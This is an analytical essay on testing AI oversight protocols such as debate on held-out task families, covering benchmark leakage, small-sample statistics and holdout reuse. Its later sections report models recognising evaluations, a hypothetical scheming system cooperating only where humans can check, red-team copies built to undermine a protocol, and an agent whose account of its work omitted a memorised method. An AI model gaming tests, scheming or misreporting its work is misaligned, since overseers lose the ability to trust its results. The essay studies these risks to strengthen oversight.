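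Unlike CASP, an oversight contest also needs a gap in capability between the strong model and the judge. That gap can change whenever a company releases a new model, so the set-up checks would have to be run shortly before the test. The organizers would have to run them, because entrants who did so would see the questions. The organizers would also want different problems from First Proof's, because a problem that no model can solve leaves the honest side of a debate without a correct answer to defend. The strong model should be right on many questions and wrong on many others.

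First Proof's graded solutions might be more useful for testing oversight than its problems. The second round produced 39 AI-written solutions with verdicts from expert referees, and a test could ask whether a weaker judge reaches the same verdicts with the help of a debate. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and glossed over the most difficult ones, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. These are flaws that a good critic could point out to a judge. But 39 solutions to ten problems are too few for a serious test, and the organizers published the referees' reports, so newer models may have read them.

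### Who holds the questions and the answers

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a company pays for a test of its own models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI also needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

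In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI also said it should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

Later scores give some indication of whether OpenAI's access mattered. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI had entirely withheld 20 of the 48 problems in a smaller, even harder set. The model solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

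There is no good evidence that access inflated the scores, but the check is weak because a holdout meant to expose cheating has to be large enough to detect it, and this one had only 53 solutions. The 95% interval for the ten-point difference in the main set runs from roughly −5 to +25 points.

Protocol designers should not see the questions or the answers in a held-out task family until the protocol is frozen. If the designers of a debate protocol read the questions, they could notice that most depend on long definitions and raise the word limit without seeing a single answer. Hiding only the answers may be reasonable for a mathematics benchmark.

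Secrecy makes it harder for readers to check that the outsider acted fairly. The outsider can address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file before the freeze. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them. After the test, the outsider releases the file, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

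Running the test can also leak the questions. If a company's team tests a protocol on the company's model, every question passes through the company's servers. First Proof left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of its preliminary tests because the model wasn't available under a no-retention arrangement. It still had to send the problems to the companies' models for the final test, but this exposure matters less when each problem is used in only one round.

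An answer may also be public without anyone involved knowing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

Outsiders may also have interests that bias their choice of tasks. A rival laboratory invited to pick hard task families might want the protocol to fail, while a group that depends on the authors' company for funding might pick tasks that are too easy. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which supplied systems for its October test. It discloses the donations and publishes its problems, referee reports and logs, so others can at least look for signs of favouritism.

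### Tests that expire

A test can lose its value without a leak, because newer models may be trained on the published solution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training time, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no gain that Owen and Bye would count. By the time they finished the write-up in October 2026, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper.

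One of these, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Its account of its work didn't mention the method, but it had searched the provided code for the method's name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Astra's result therefore can't show whether it is better than the older models at inventing things, which the test was meant to measure.

An oversight test can expire in the same way, and the effect depends on which model has seen the answers. If the judge has, it can answer without the debate, and the protocol will seem useless. If only the debaters have, they may give the right answer without being able to explain it, so the judge gets poor arguments from models that look very capable. Checking only accuracy during set-up would miss this second problem.

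Organizers can keep a test useful for longer by using questions whose answers don't exist yet when the models are trained, as CASP does with unpublished protein structures. They could also keep the original judge and debaters for later comparisons, although companies eventually withdraw old models. Repeated use also makes a test less useful, since the next team can learn something about it from each published score.

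### Has anyone put all the parts together?

A complete test would combine a frozen protocol, task families chosen by outsiders and a written failure criterion. As of December 5, 2026, none of the best-known oversight experiments has all three, although a less prominent or unpublished one might.

In the closest examples, each team chose its own test tasks, although Kenton and colleagues reused most of an existing protocol, Wen and colleagues fixed the components of their methods, and Recchia and colleagues registered their predictions.

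A team that already preregisters its experiments could add a basic form of outside selection with little extra work. The plan could list the conditions a task family must meet and name an outside group that will choose qualifying families at random once the plan is public.

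## How much can a few held-out task families prove?

Even when an outside group draws the task families at random, there may be too few of them. The sample size for a claim about new kinds of task is the number of families, however many questions each one contains. With five families, a protocol could pass every one and still fail on nearly half of the families it might be used on.

### More questions or more families

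The invented debate protocol that failed on medicine still had an average gain of 5.3 points over 4,000 questions in four families, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 6.8. That interval applies only to new questions about the same four subjects. To estimate the average gain across all the subjects it could have drawn, the team has only four data points (gains of 9, 11, 7 and −6). The 95% interval then runs from −7.0 to 17.5, so the results are weak evidence about how the protocol would do on a fifth subject.

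The uncertainty in an average gain has two parts. With k families and n questions in each:

variance of the average = (variance between families) / k + (variance between questions) / (k × n)

Adding more questions shrinks only the second part. Suppose the true gain varies between families with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and debate changes whether the judge is right on a quarter of the questions, as the earlier plan assumed.

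| Families | Questions per family | Total questions | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.9 points |

Asking ten times as many questions barely helps, while spreading the original 5,000 over 50 families halves the error. Teams still tend to add questions, because each new family needs its own experts, answer key and set-up checks. But with only 100 questions per family, the gain on a single family has a standard error of five points, so the team would probably miss moderate harm there.

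### The same mistake with words

Psychologists who study language ran into this problem decades ago. Suppose an experiment finds that people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words, but it doesn't show that nouns in general are recognized faster. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) criticized researchers who treated their participants as a sample from a larger population but their words as if they were the whole language. In statistical terms, they modelled people as a random effect and words as a fixed effect. Clark proposed a test that allows for both kinds of sampling, and for a time the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected papers to report it.

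Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for only one kind of sampling gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same habit in brain imaging. Of 100 randomly chosen experiments, 63 used pictures, words or other stimuli that clearly stood for a larger population, yet the team knew of no primary study that had modelled both people and stimuli as samples. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation cut the standardized effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. The standard analysis, which ignores this variation, therefore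 became more misleading as participants were added and less so as stimuli were added.

In an oversight test, questions take the place of participants and families take the place of stimuli. Suppose a protocol has no average effect, its true gain varies between families by the same 3.7 points, and a team tests it on five families. If the team calculates its 95% interval from the questions alone, it will find a false effect 18% of the time with 200 questions per family, 44% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000, instead of the intended 5%. Half of these false effects will look like gains.

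In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument from stimuli to tasks and research sites. Yarkoni argued that researchers clearly intend to generalize over these too but rarely model them as random effects, so their conclusions are much broader than their statistics support. A paper overgeneralizes in the same way if it tests debate on four datasets and concludes that debate helps weaker judges.

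*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) rejects the diagnosis and argues that the proposal can't work because nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) also disagrees, arguing that generalization comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that testing in more settings can't replace such theories.

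Nobody can list every task that a future supervisor will face, but a team can list 60 subjects and sample from them, and its statistics will then hold for that list. A theory could support predictions about subjects that aren't on any list, for example if debate helps exactly when the critic is better than the judge. Researchers would still have to test that rule on task families they didn't choose to suit it, and the number of those families matters just as much.

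### A clean record on a handful of families

Suppose a protocol succeeds on every one of k families drawn at random. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^k. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
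| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

These are pessimistic limits rather than best guesses. A protocol that passes on five families may well work on almost all task families, but the test can't rule out that it fails on 45% of them.

A single failure in ten families raises the upper bound from 26% to 39%. To get the bound under 5%, the team would need 93 families with one failure, instead of 59 with none. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues used nine datasets, which they hadn't drawn at random, and Recchia and colleagues used about four subjects.

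The bounds are tighter when the claim covers only a short list of families. If a list has 20 families and the protocol passes on ten drawn from it, it probably fails on at most three of the 20 (15%), because the team has already checked half the list. This is a good reason to state the list precisely, as long as the team doesn't claim that the result covers "new tasks" in general.

### The average gain and the next family

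Pass-or-fail results discard the size of each gain. Suppose a team measures gains of 8, 5, 1, −2 and 6 points on five families. The mean is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 4.04, so the calculation for the average is:

- standard error = 4.04 / √5 = 1.81
- 95% interval = 3.6 ± 2.78 × 1.81, or about −1.4 to 8.6

The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from only five values. With 1,000 questions per family, an interval calculated from the questions alone would run from about 2.2 to 5.0, and the team would report a clear gain even though its data are compatible with no gain.

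Someone deciding whether to use the protocol for tax advice needs a different interval, one for the gain on a single new family. It has to include both the uncertainty about the average and the differences between families:

- standard deviation for a new family = 4.04 × √(1 + 1/5) = 4.42
- 95% interval = 3.6 ± 2.78 × 4.42, or about −8.7 to 15.9

So the protocol might help a great deal with tax advice or do serious harm. Asking more questions would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because sampling noise accounts for only about 2.5 of the 16.3 squared points of variance between the five measured gains. The rest implies a true standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

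More families would make the estimate of the average gain more precise. If the mean and spread stayed the same, eight families would be just enough to exclude zero. Showing that the average gain exceeds three points, the threshold in the earlier plan, would take nearly 180, because the observed average of 3.6 is so close to 3. The interval for one new family would still run from about −4.3 to 11.5 even with an unlimited number of families, because the families really do differ. The team can narrow it further only by learning which families the protocol suits.

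### Passing by luck

A mediocre protocol can also pass every held-out family by chance. A protocol that works on half of all families has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing on three drawn at random. If researchers test ten such protocols independently, the chance that at least one passes all three is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%. If they reported only the successes, the field would probably end up with a "validated" protocol that works on only half of all families.

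Suppose instead that one of the ten is good and works on 90% of families. It passes on all three with probability 73%, so it will usually be among those that pass. But if someone picks one of the ten at random and it passes, the chance that it is the good one is only 39%.

Requiring success on eight families would cut the chance that any of ten mediocre protocols passes to 4%, but the good protocol would then pass only 43% of the time. A small test therefore forces a choice between accepting bad protocols and rejecting good ones. Registering every test, including the failed ones, doesn't remove this problem, but it lets readers see whether a single success came from one test or ten.

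### What the numbers take for granted

All three calculations assume random and independent families. If the authors chose the families, or an outsider picked them for being hard, the formulas don't apply, for the reasons given in the last section. The calculation about luck also assumes that the ten protocols succeed or fail independently, but ten small variations on one debate prompt would mostly pass or fail together.

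Independence is harder to secure than it looks. A random draw from a list is enough if the claim stops at that list. But suppose the list is mostly legal subjects and the team draws contract law, employment law and insurance law. The results share whatever is peculiar to law, so for a claim about expert work in general they amount to fewer than three separate tests. If the gains on any two families have a correlation of r, then k families carry about as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

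k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If results across task families have a correlation of 0.3, five families provide as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones, ten provide as much as 2.7, and adding more can never raise this above 3.3. Drawing families from different fields, such as law, science and programming, would help more than adding further legal subjects.

The intervals for the gains also assume that gains roughly follow a normal distribution, which five values are too few to check. If debate helps a little on most subjects and fails disastrously on a few, a sample of five families may easily include none of those few. The pass-or-fail bounds don't depend on that assumption, but they do assume that the team can tell a pass from a failure, which it often can't when a family's true gain is close to zero.

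### What happens when a test is used twice

The calculations also assume that the protocol is frozen and that its designers have learned nothing from the test families. This can hold only for the first test. Once designers see the results, they can change the protocol in response, and the next score on the same families will tend to be too high, a problem called adaptive overfitting. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because models whose design was influenced by the test data are no longer independent of it.

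*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each, with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check individual attributes, which seems like a sensible precaution.

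Their remedy is a "reusable holdout", a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout data. The main version, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst submits something to score, such as a classifier, and Thresholdout computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, Thresholdout returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
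3. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. An analyst who can't learn much about individual records can't easily build a classifier that fits their quirks. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

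Thresholdout can use n holdout records to answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, provided that fewer than roughly n² of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes an alternative.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a simpler method for contests where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method publishes a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so participants can't learn from small, lucky fluctuations.

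Blum and Hardt showed the need for this with an attack on ordinary leaderboards. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them. They tried this with 12,000 hidden labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The vote scored better than chance on the leaderboard but stayed at chance on the other 8,000 labels.

With k submissions and n labels, such an attack can distort an ordinary leaderboard by an amount that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder's worst-case error grows only like (log k / n)^(1/3), so even a very large number of submissions adds little error. Participants with several accounts weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams testing on the same families would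 presumably raise a similar problem.

### Why neither method rescues a small set of families

Both methods assume that the holdout data are many independent draws from one distribution. If the claim is about new task families, each family counts as one draw, so 5,000 tasks from 5 families give a sample size of 5.

Five task families are too few for this kind of guarantee, even without any reuse. Suppose a team fixes 20 protocols in advance and measures the success rate of each. By the standard bound that Blum and Hardt start from, all 20 measured rates would be within 1.8 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, if the team used 10,000 independent questions, but only within 82 points if it used five independent families. Protecting against reuse requires even more data. For 20 queries, a tolerance of ten points and the smallest possible budget, Dwork and colleagues' main theorem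 requires more than a million holdout records. They don't intend its constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with far less data, but it still used 10,000 records.

Adding noise also works poorly for hiding results when there are so few. With five families, the success rate moves in steps of 20 points, so noise large enough to conceal one family's result would make the overall score useless. The Ladder has a similar problem, since its practical version sets the margin at about one standard error. In the earlier model of tuning, where the family-specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for comparing two variants on five families would be about 3.2 points. A variant with a real advantage of two points would usually fail to exceed that margin, and one with no advantage would exceed it nearly one time in five.

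Teams' comments about their results often reveal more about the held-out tasks than the scores do. If a team announces that its protocol failed on medicine, other designers know to study medicine next, however the score is reported.

Both methods could still be useful inside a family. An organizer could use the Ladder to keep scores on contract-law questions accurate while teams submit hundreds of versions. But a protocol that is better only at contract law would still pass that test.

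The safest policy is to use each held-out family once and then move it to the development set, but this uses up the families quickly. A team with 12 held-out families can run one test, where a clean record gives an upper bound of 22%, or three tests of four families each, where a clean record on any one test gives an upper bound of 53%.

### Reused benchmarks have held up surprisingly well

In practice, reuse has done much less damage than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that thousands of papers had used. The best models kept their lead on the new images, whereas they should have lost it if those papers had been overfitting to the old ones. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes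 the ranking on new data as remarkably consistent with the old one and says its authors were deeply surprised.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they compared scores on the reused test data with scores on fresh data from the same distribution and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had found the same in one contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions.

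Blum and Hardt suggest a reason. If people use the test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect already following the Ladder algorithm. The leading entries in that contest also made mostly the same mistakes, so the submissions were equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

The evidence on automatic tuning is less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of searches, continued tuning improved the validation score but made the chosen settings worse on new data, at least to some degree. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that tuning on the test set is common, but that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every model in the comparison is tuned this way.

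This evidence should reassure an oversight team that reuses a large set of questions from one family, but it is much less relevant to new families because the fresh Kaggle data came from the same distribution as the old data. Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet's original procedure, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to years of reuse. If a careful copy of one dataset can shift scores that much, stable rankings on that dataset are little help in predicting what happens when the subject changes from stories to contracts.

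Oversight tests also differ from ImageNet in two ways that make reuse riskier. They usually have hundreds of questions instead of tens of thousands, and most offer only two options. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder with many classes.

Recent evidence from language models is less comforting. Chen and colleagues' agents developed jailbreak fixes on one benchmark, and those fixes did almost nothing on the others. This is closer to a test on new task families than the Kaggle study is, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from reusing the benchmark. Some of the gains may have been real but specific to that benchmark's style of attack.

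Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and contestants have limited time to spend on a competition. In Anthropic's April study, only an extremely tight submission limit helped against AI agents, so results from human contestants may be a poor guide to what happens when agents develop oversight protocols.

To estimate how much of a drop in score comes from luck and reuse, a team could hold back both fresh questions from its development families and whole new families, then compare the two drops. The comparison would be rough with only a few families.

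## What do these tests leave unknown about supervising superhuman systems?

Even a perfect record on held-out families applies only to kinds of task that could have been in the test. To conclude that a protocol will let people supervise a superhuman system, a team needs three premises:

1. The protocol worked on the held-out families.
2. Those families resemble the intended use in every way that matters to the protocol.
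3. The AI system behaves the same way in the test and in use.

A frozen protocol, a written failure criterion and outside selection can support the first premise, although the small number of task families limits the strength of the statistical evidence. These safeguards do little to support the other two premises.

### Every test needs an answer key

The second premise is hard to support because researchers can't test a protocol on tasks that nobody can check, which is where people most need oversight. Bowman and colleagues centred their sandwiching design on tasks where human specialists succeed. Clymer and colleagues built their 69 shifts as analogies for moving from tasks where human feedback is reliable to tasks where it isn't, but they still had to know the right answers on both sides of every shift.

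Random selection doesn't help, because uncheckable tasks can't be drawn. Suppose 60% of the tasks a company wants to supervise are checkable and 40% aren't, and the protocol succeeds on 90% of the checkable ones. Its overall success rate could be as low as 54% (0.6 × 0.9) if it fails on every uncheckable task, or as high as 94% (0.54 + 0.4) if it succeeds on all of them. Testing more checkable families makes the 90% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow the 40-point range.

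The true figure is probably not near the top of that range. Questions with agreed answers often contain decisive evidence that an honest debater can show the judge, such as a contract clause or an input that crashes a program. Set-up checks add to the bias. For example, the invented debate plan required experts to agree with 95% of the answer key, which is sensible for scoring but excludes any subject on which experts often disagree.

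When the experts are right, an answer key also can't distinguish a protocol that leads judges to the truth from one that leads them to whatever experts would say, because both get the same score. A team could tell them apart using experiments whose results surprised most experts, as long as the models' training data ended before the results came out.

The judge in the test also has to resemble the judge in use. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on model judges, so we may learn little about human supervisors from a test with model judges. Replacing one judge with a panel could also change the result. When similar models deliberated as a panel, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a correct initial answer than an incorrect one. With diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

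Some differences appear only when a method is used. For example, the label-correcting method from Anthropic's April study worked on a chat dataset but had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

### Subjects that are hard but checkable

Radhakrishnan and colleagues reply that researchers can narrow the gap by choosing the subject matter of their tests well. A team could test its protocol on cryptography, to use their example. The protocol would then need to carry over only to a similar subject of similar difficulty. The team can also run the test on the AI systems it plans to deploy, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

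This works best when the two subjects are close. Radhakrishnan and colleagues have in mind moving from cryptography to another field of computer science. They concede that moving from cryptography to population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, would probably be harder than moving to more difficult problems.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a test of this kind using string theory. Researchers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who know little string theory would then try to reproduce those results by using the protocol to supervise the model. This is sandwiching at the edge of human knowledge, and it is a much harder test than exam questions.

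It still leaves out what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which worries him most. This includes philosophy and planning for AI systems that don't exist yet. In most sciences, people can evaluate an idea by experiment or by checking the mathematics, but in conceptual research they can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing. String theory has few experiments, but specialists can check its mathematics.

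Carlsmith suggests some substitutes for conceptual research:

- narrow philosophical questions on which philosophers mostly agree about which arguments are good
- forecasts of events that happened after the model's training data ended
- arguments with subtle mistakes that researchers have inserted on purpose
- predictions about a simulated society, which researchers can check by running the simulation

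These would be useful held-out families because they are closer to conceptual research than two-option questions about programs. However, each replaces an open-ended judgment with a task that has a known answer. For example, an inserted mistake may be easier to find than one its author believes is correct.

### Research that needs judgment throughout

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is more pessimistic about this kind of transfer. It concerns tasks that require judgment and have no clear standard of success, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the system a company wants to release. Debate can break a large question into smaller ones, but some of those will still need this kind of judgment. The paper acknowledges that splitting the question would still help if people judged the parts better than the whole, but leaves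 open how often they would.

The answers to the smaller questions also have to be combined. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Ten studies each have a 50% chance of exposing any scheming, and none raises false alarms. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and could not have exposed anything, the chance of scheming is about 9%.

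A judge could therefore use a debate to assess every study correctly and still underestimate the overall risk about 90-fold. A test of separate two-option questions would not reveal this weakness, because the judge never has to combine uncertain answers.

The paper suggests tests that come closer, such as predicting sets of related events or continuing research projects that people finished after the model's training data ended. These are good candidates for held-out families. But the selection problem remains, because the projects with clear answers are the ones that people managed to settle.

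These tests also risk being circular. The paper points out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task without being able to evaluate performance on that task. It suggests either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or getting better at evaluating the task, perhaps through scalable oversight. The second approach can't validate an oversight protocol without an independent method of evaluation.

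### A new subject or a harder problem

A protocol may generalize to new subjects but not to harder problems, or the reverse. Carlsmith describes a way to test generalization to harder problems. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, researchers can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3. A team could test a protocol the same way by developing it on level 1 and freezing it before trying level 2.

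How far this evidence reaches depends on how quickly performance falls as problems get harder. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes leaving the model worse than before training.

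Passing a test one level up is weak evidence that a protocol will work on problems several levels up. Researchers would learn more by developing a protocol on level 1 and testing it on levels 2, 3 and 4, where people can still check the answers, to see how quickly the gain shrinks.

The fading may partly reflect the training method, since Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on simpler problems helped with harder ones under every method it tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. It also found that models struggled more with the same procedure in a different form than with harder problems. This is some evidence against Radhakrishnan and colleagues' intuition that a change of subject is the easier step, although a change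 of form is not quite the same as a change of subject.

Both papers study what models learn from training, not how well judges reach verdicts. The closest evidence on judges comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared sets of exam questions and found that debate had little effect on one set and did a lot of harm on a harder one.

It is hard to tell which problems are more difficult for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as school grade, mostly had little to do with how difficult problems were for models. Problems with longer answers tended to be harder for models in one set of mathematics problems (a rank correlation of 0.56), but slightly easier in a broad set of exam questions (−0.28). Final-year law questions may therefore be no harder for a team's models than first-year ones. The team would do better to measure how often the judge and the strong model each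 get the questions right.

A team should also test both changes together. Suppose it develops a debate protocol on easy contract-law questions and then finds these gains in judge accuracy:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | +9 points | +5 points |
| Medicine | +6 points | −4 points |

Debate's gain was four points smaller on hard law questions than on easy ones, and three points smaller on easy medical questions than on easy law questions. If the team had tested only those two changes and added the losses, it would have expected a two-point gain on hard medical questions, but debate made judges worse there. Of the four combinations of subject and difficulty, hard questions in a new subject are the closest to the intended use.

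### When the system can tell that it is a test

The third premise fails if the system recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

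The researchers asked the models directly, so the study doesn't show that the models would think about this unprompted or act on it. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Held-out families may be especially easy for models to recognize as tests. Li and colleagues asked models, among other things, whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good response would look like. Somebody does know in a test family, but nobody does in the intended use, and a team can't remove that difference by disguising the format. Radhakrishnan and colleagues warn that a scheming system could cooperate on subjects that people can check and cause problems on the others.

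If a system always recognizes the test and cooperates, its results will look just like those of a trustworthy system, no matter how many task families are added. Recognition can also make a protocol look worse than it is, because a system may behave badly in a simulation if it believes nothing real is at stake.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe one response, a contest that does not assume the model behaves well. One team designs a protocol, a second team produces copies of the strong model that try to undermine it, and the first team has to show that the protocol still works with those copies. Held-out families would fit well into this contest, with the protocol frozen before the attackers begin. The result would no longer depend on the system behaving the same way in both settings, but it would depend on the attackers being at least as resourceful as a real scheming system. Radhakrishnan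 and colleagues think the contest is probably too harsh on methods that read a model's internal workings, because the attackers would be free to reshape those workings.

### Explaining why the protocol works

Nobody can check the second premise directly, so a team needs a reason to believe it. Commenting in 2021 on a draft of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that researchers should list the conditions that held in their experiment and might be necessary for its success. For example, one condition may be that the AI was too weak to model human psychology in detail, or that the researchers applied only a little optimization.

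*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to generalize should explain how the protocol makes up for the supervisor's weakness and why it would also do so in real use. Suppose an AI drafts a law. To supervise it, a person has to read the draft, predict its effects, and decide whether those effects meet the law's goals. An AI assistant could take over the first two jobs, and oversight would then depend on how well the person does the third.

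The post illustrates this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames, in which a good clue leads a partner to certain words and away from others. A language model learned to give clues, and a simple program with a known flaw scored them. If the program neglected some of the words to avoid, a second model could help by pointing out the dangerous ones. But if the program misjudged how closely two words were related, the second model couldn't help, because the program still had to make that judgment. These results follow from how the researchers wrote the program, so they clarify the argument but aren't evidence for it.

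As with the earlier rule about the critic's lead over the judge, a team can test an explanation on held-out families, including some where it predicts no gain. Suppose the team believes that debate works because the critic finds errors that the judge would miss, and the judge can confirm them once they are pointed out:

| Held-out family | Does the critic find errors the judge misses? | Can the judge confirm them? | Prediction |
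|---|---|---|---|
| Long programs that fail on a small input | Yes | Yes | Debate helps |
| Short programs that the judge can check alone | No | Yes | No gain |
| Medical advice that depends on clinical experience | Yes | No | No gain |

If debate helped equally in all three, the protocol would look excellent, but the explanation would be wrong and the team would no longer have its reason to expect success on uncheckable tasks. If debate helped only with the long programs, the team would have reason to trust it where judges can confirm the critic's objections and to distrust it elsewhere.

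Researchers can also test an explanation of why a protocol works by removing one of its steps. Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie suggests that the exchange of arguments matters. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The gains apparently came from an independent second opinion rather than from the rebuttals.

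That is less reassuring for superhuman systems. In those pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic. When the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution, and it seldom invented an objection to a good one. The judges checked the critic's points but rarely had to resist false ones, so their success doesn't show that they could handle a critic trying to mislead them.

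The paper hypothesizes that debate could also help with less clear-cut work, such as research proposals, by turning one vague judgment into smaller objections that a judge can assess more reliably. A team could test this on past proposals whose flaws have since become clear, and compare how accurately judges assess single objections and whole proposals. It could also collect some evidence in real use by inserting known errors into work that nobody can fully check and seeing whether the critic finds them and the judge agrees. This would not show how the protocol handles errors nobody has thought of.

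### Is it too early to freeze protocols?

A sceptic could still object that oversight methods are too immature for such careful tests. In the same discussion of Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky remarked that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. Evan Hubinger, then at the same institute, argued that researchers learn more when they can quickly try many techniques. They were discussing which research to encourage, not held-out tests, but both points apply here. A team that freezes its first idea will probably use up scarce task families on something that doesn't work.

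Screening ideas on development families first avoids much of this waste. Suppose one idea in 20 works and a proper test uses up four new families. Testing all 20 would take 80 families. If the screen passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, the team would test between four and five ideas on average, using about 18 new families. The screen would also have a one-in-five chance of discarding the good idea.

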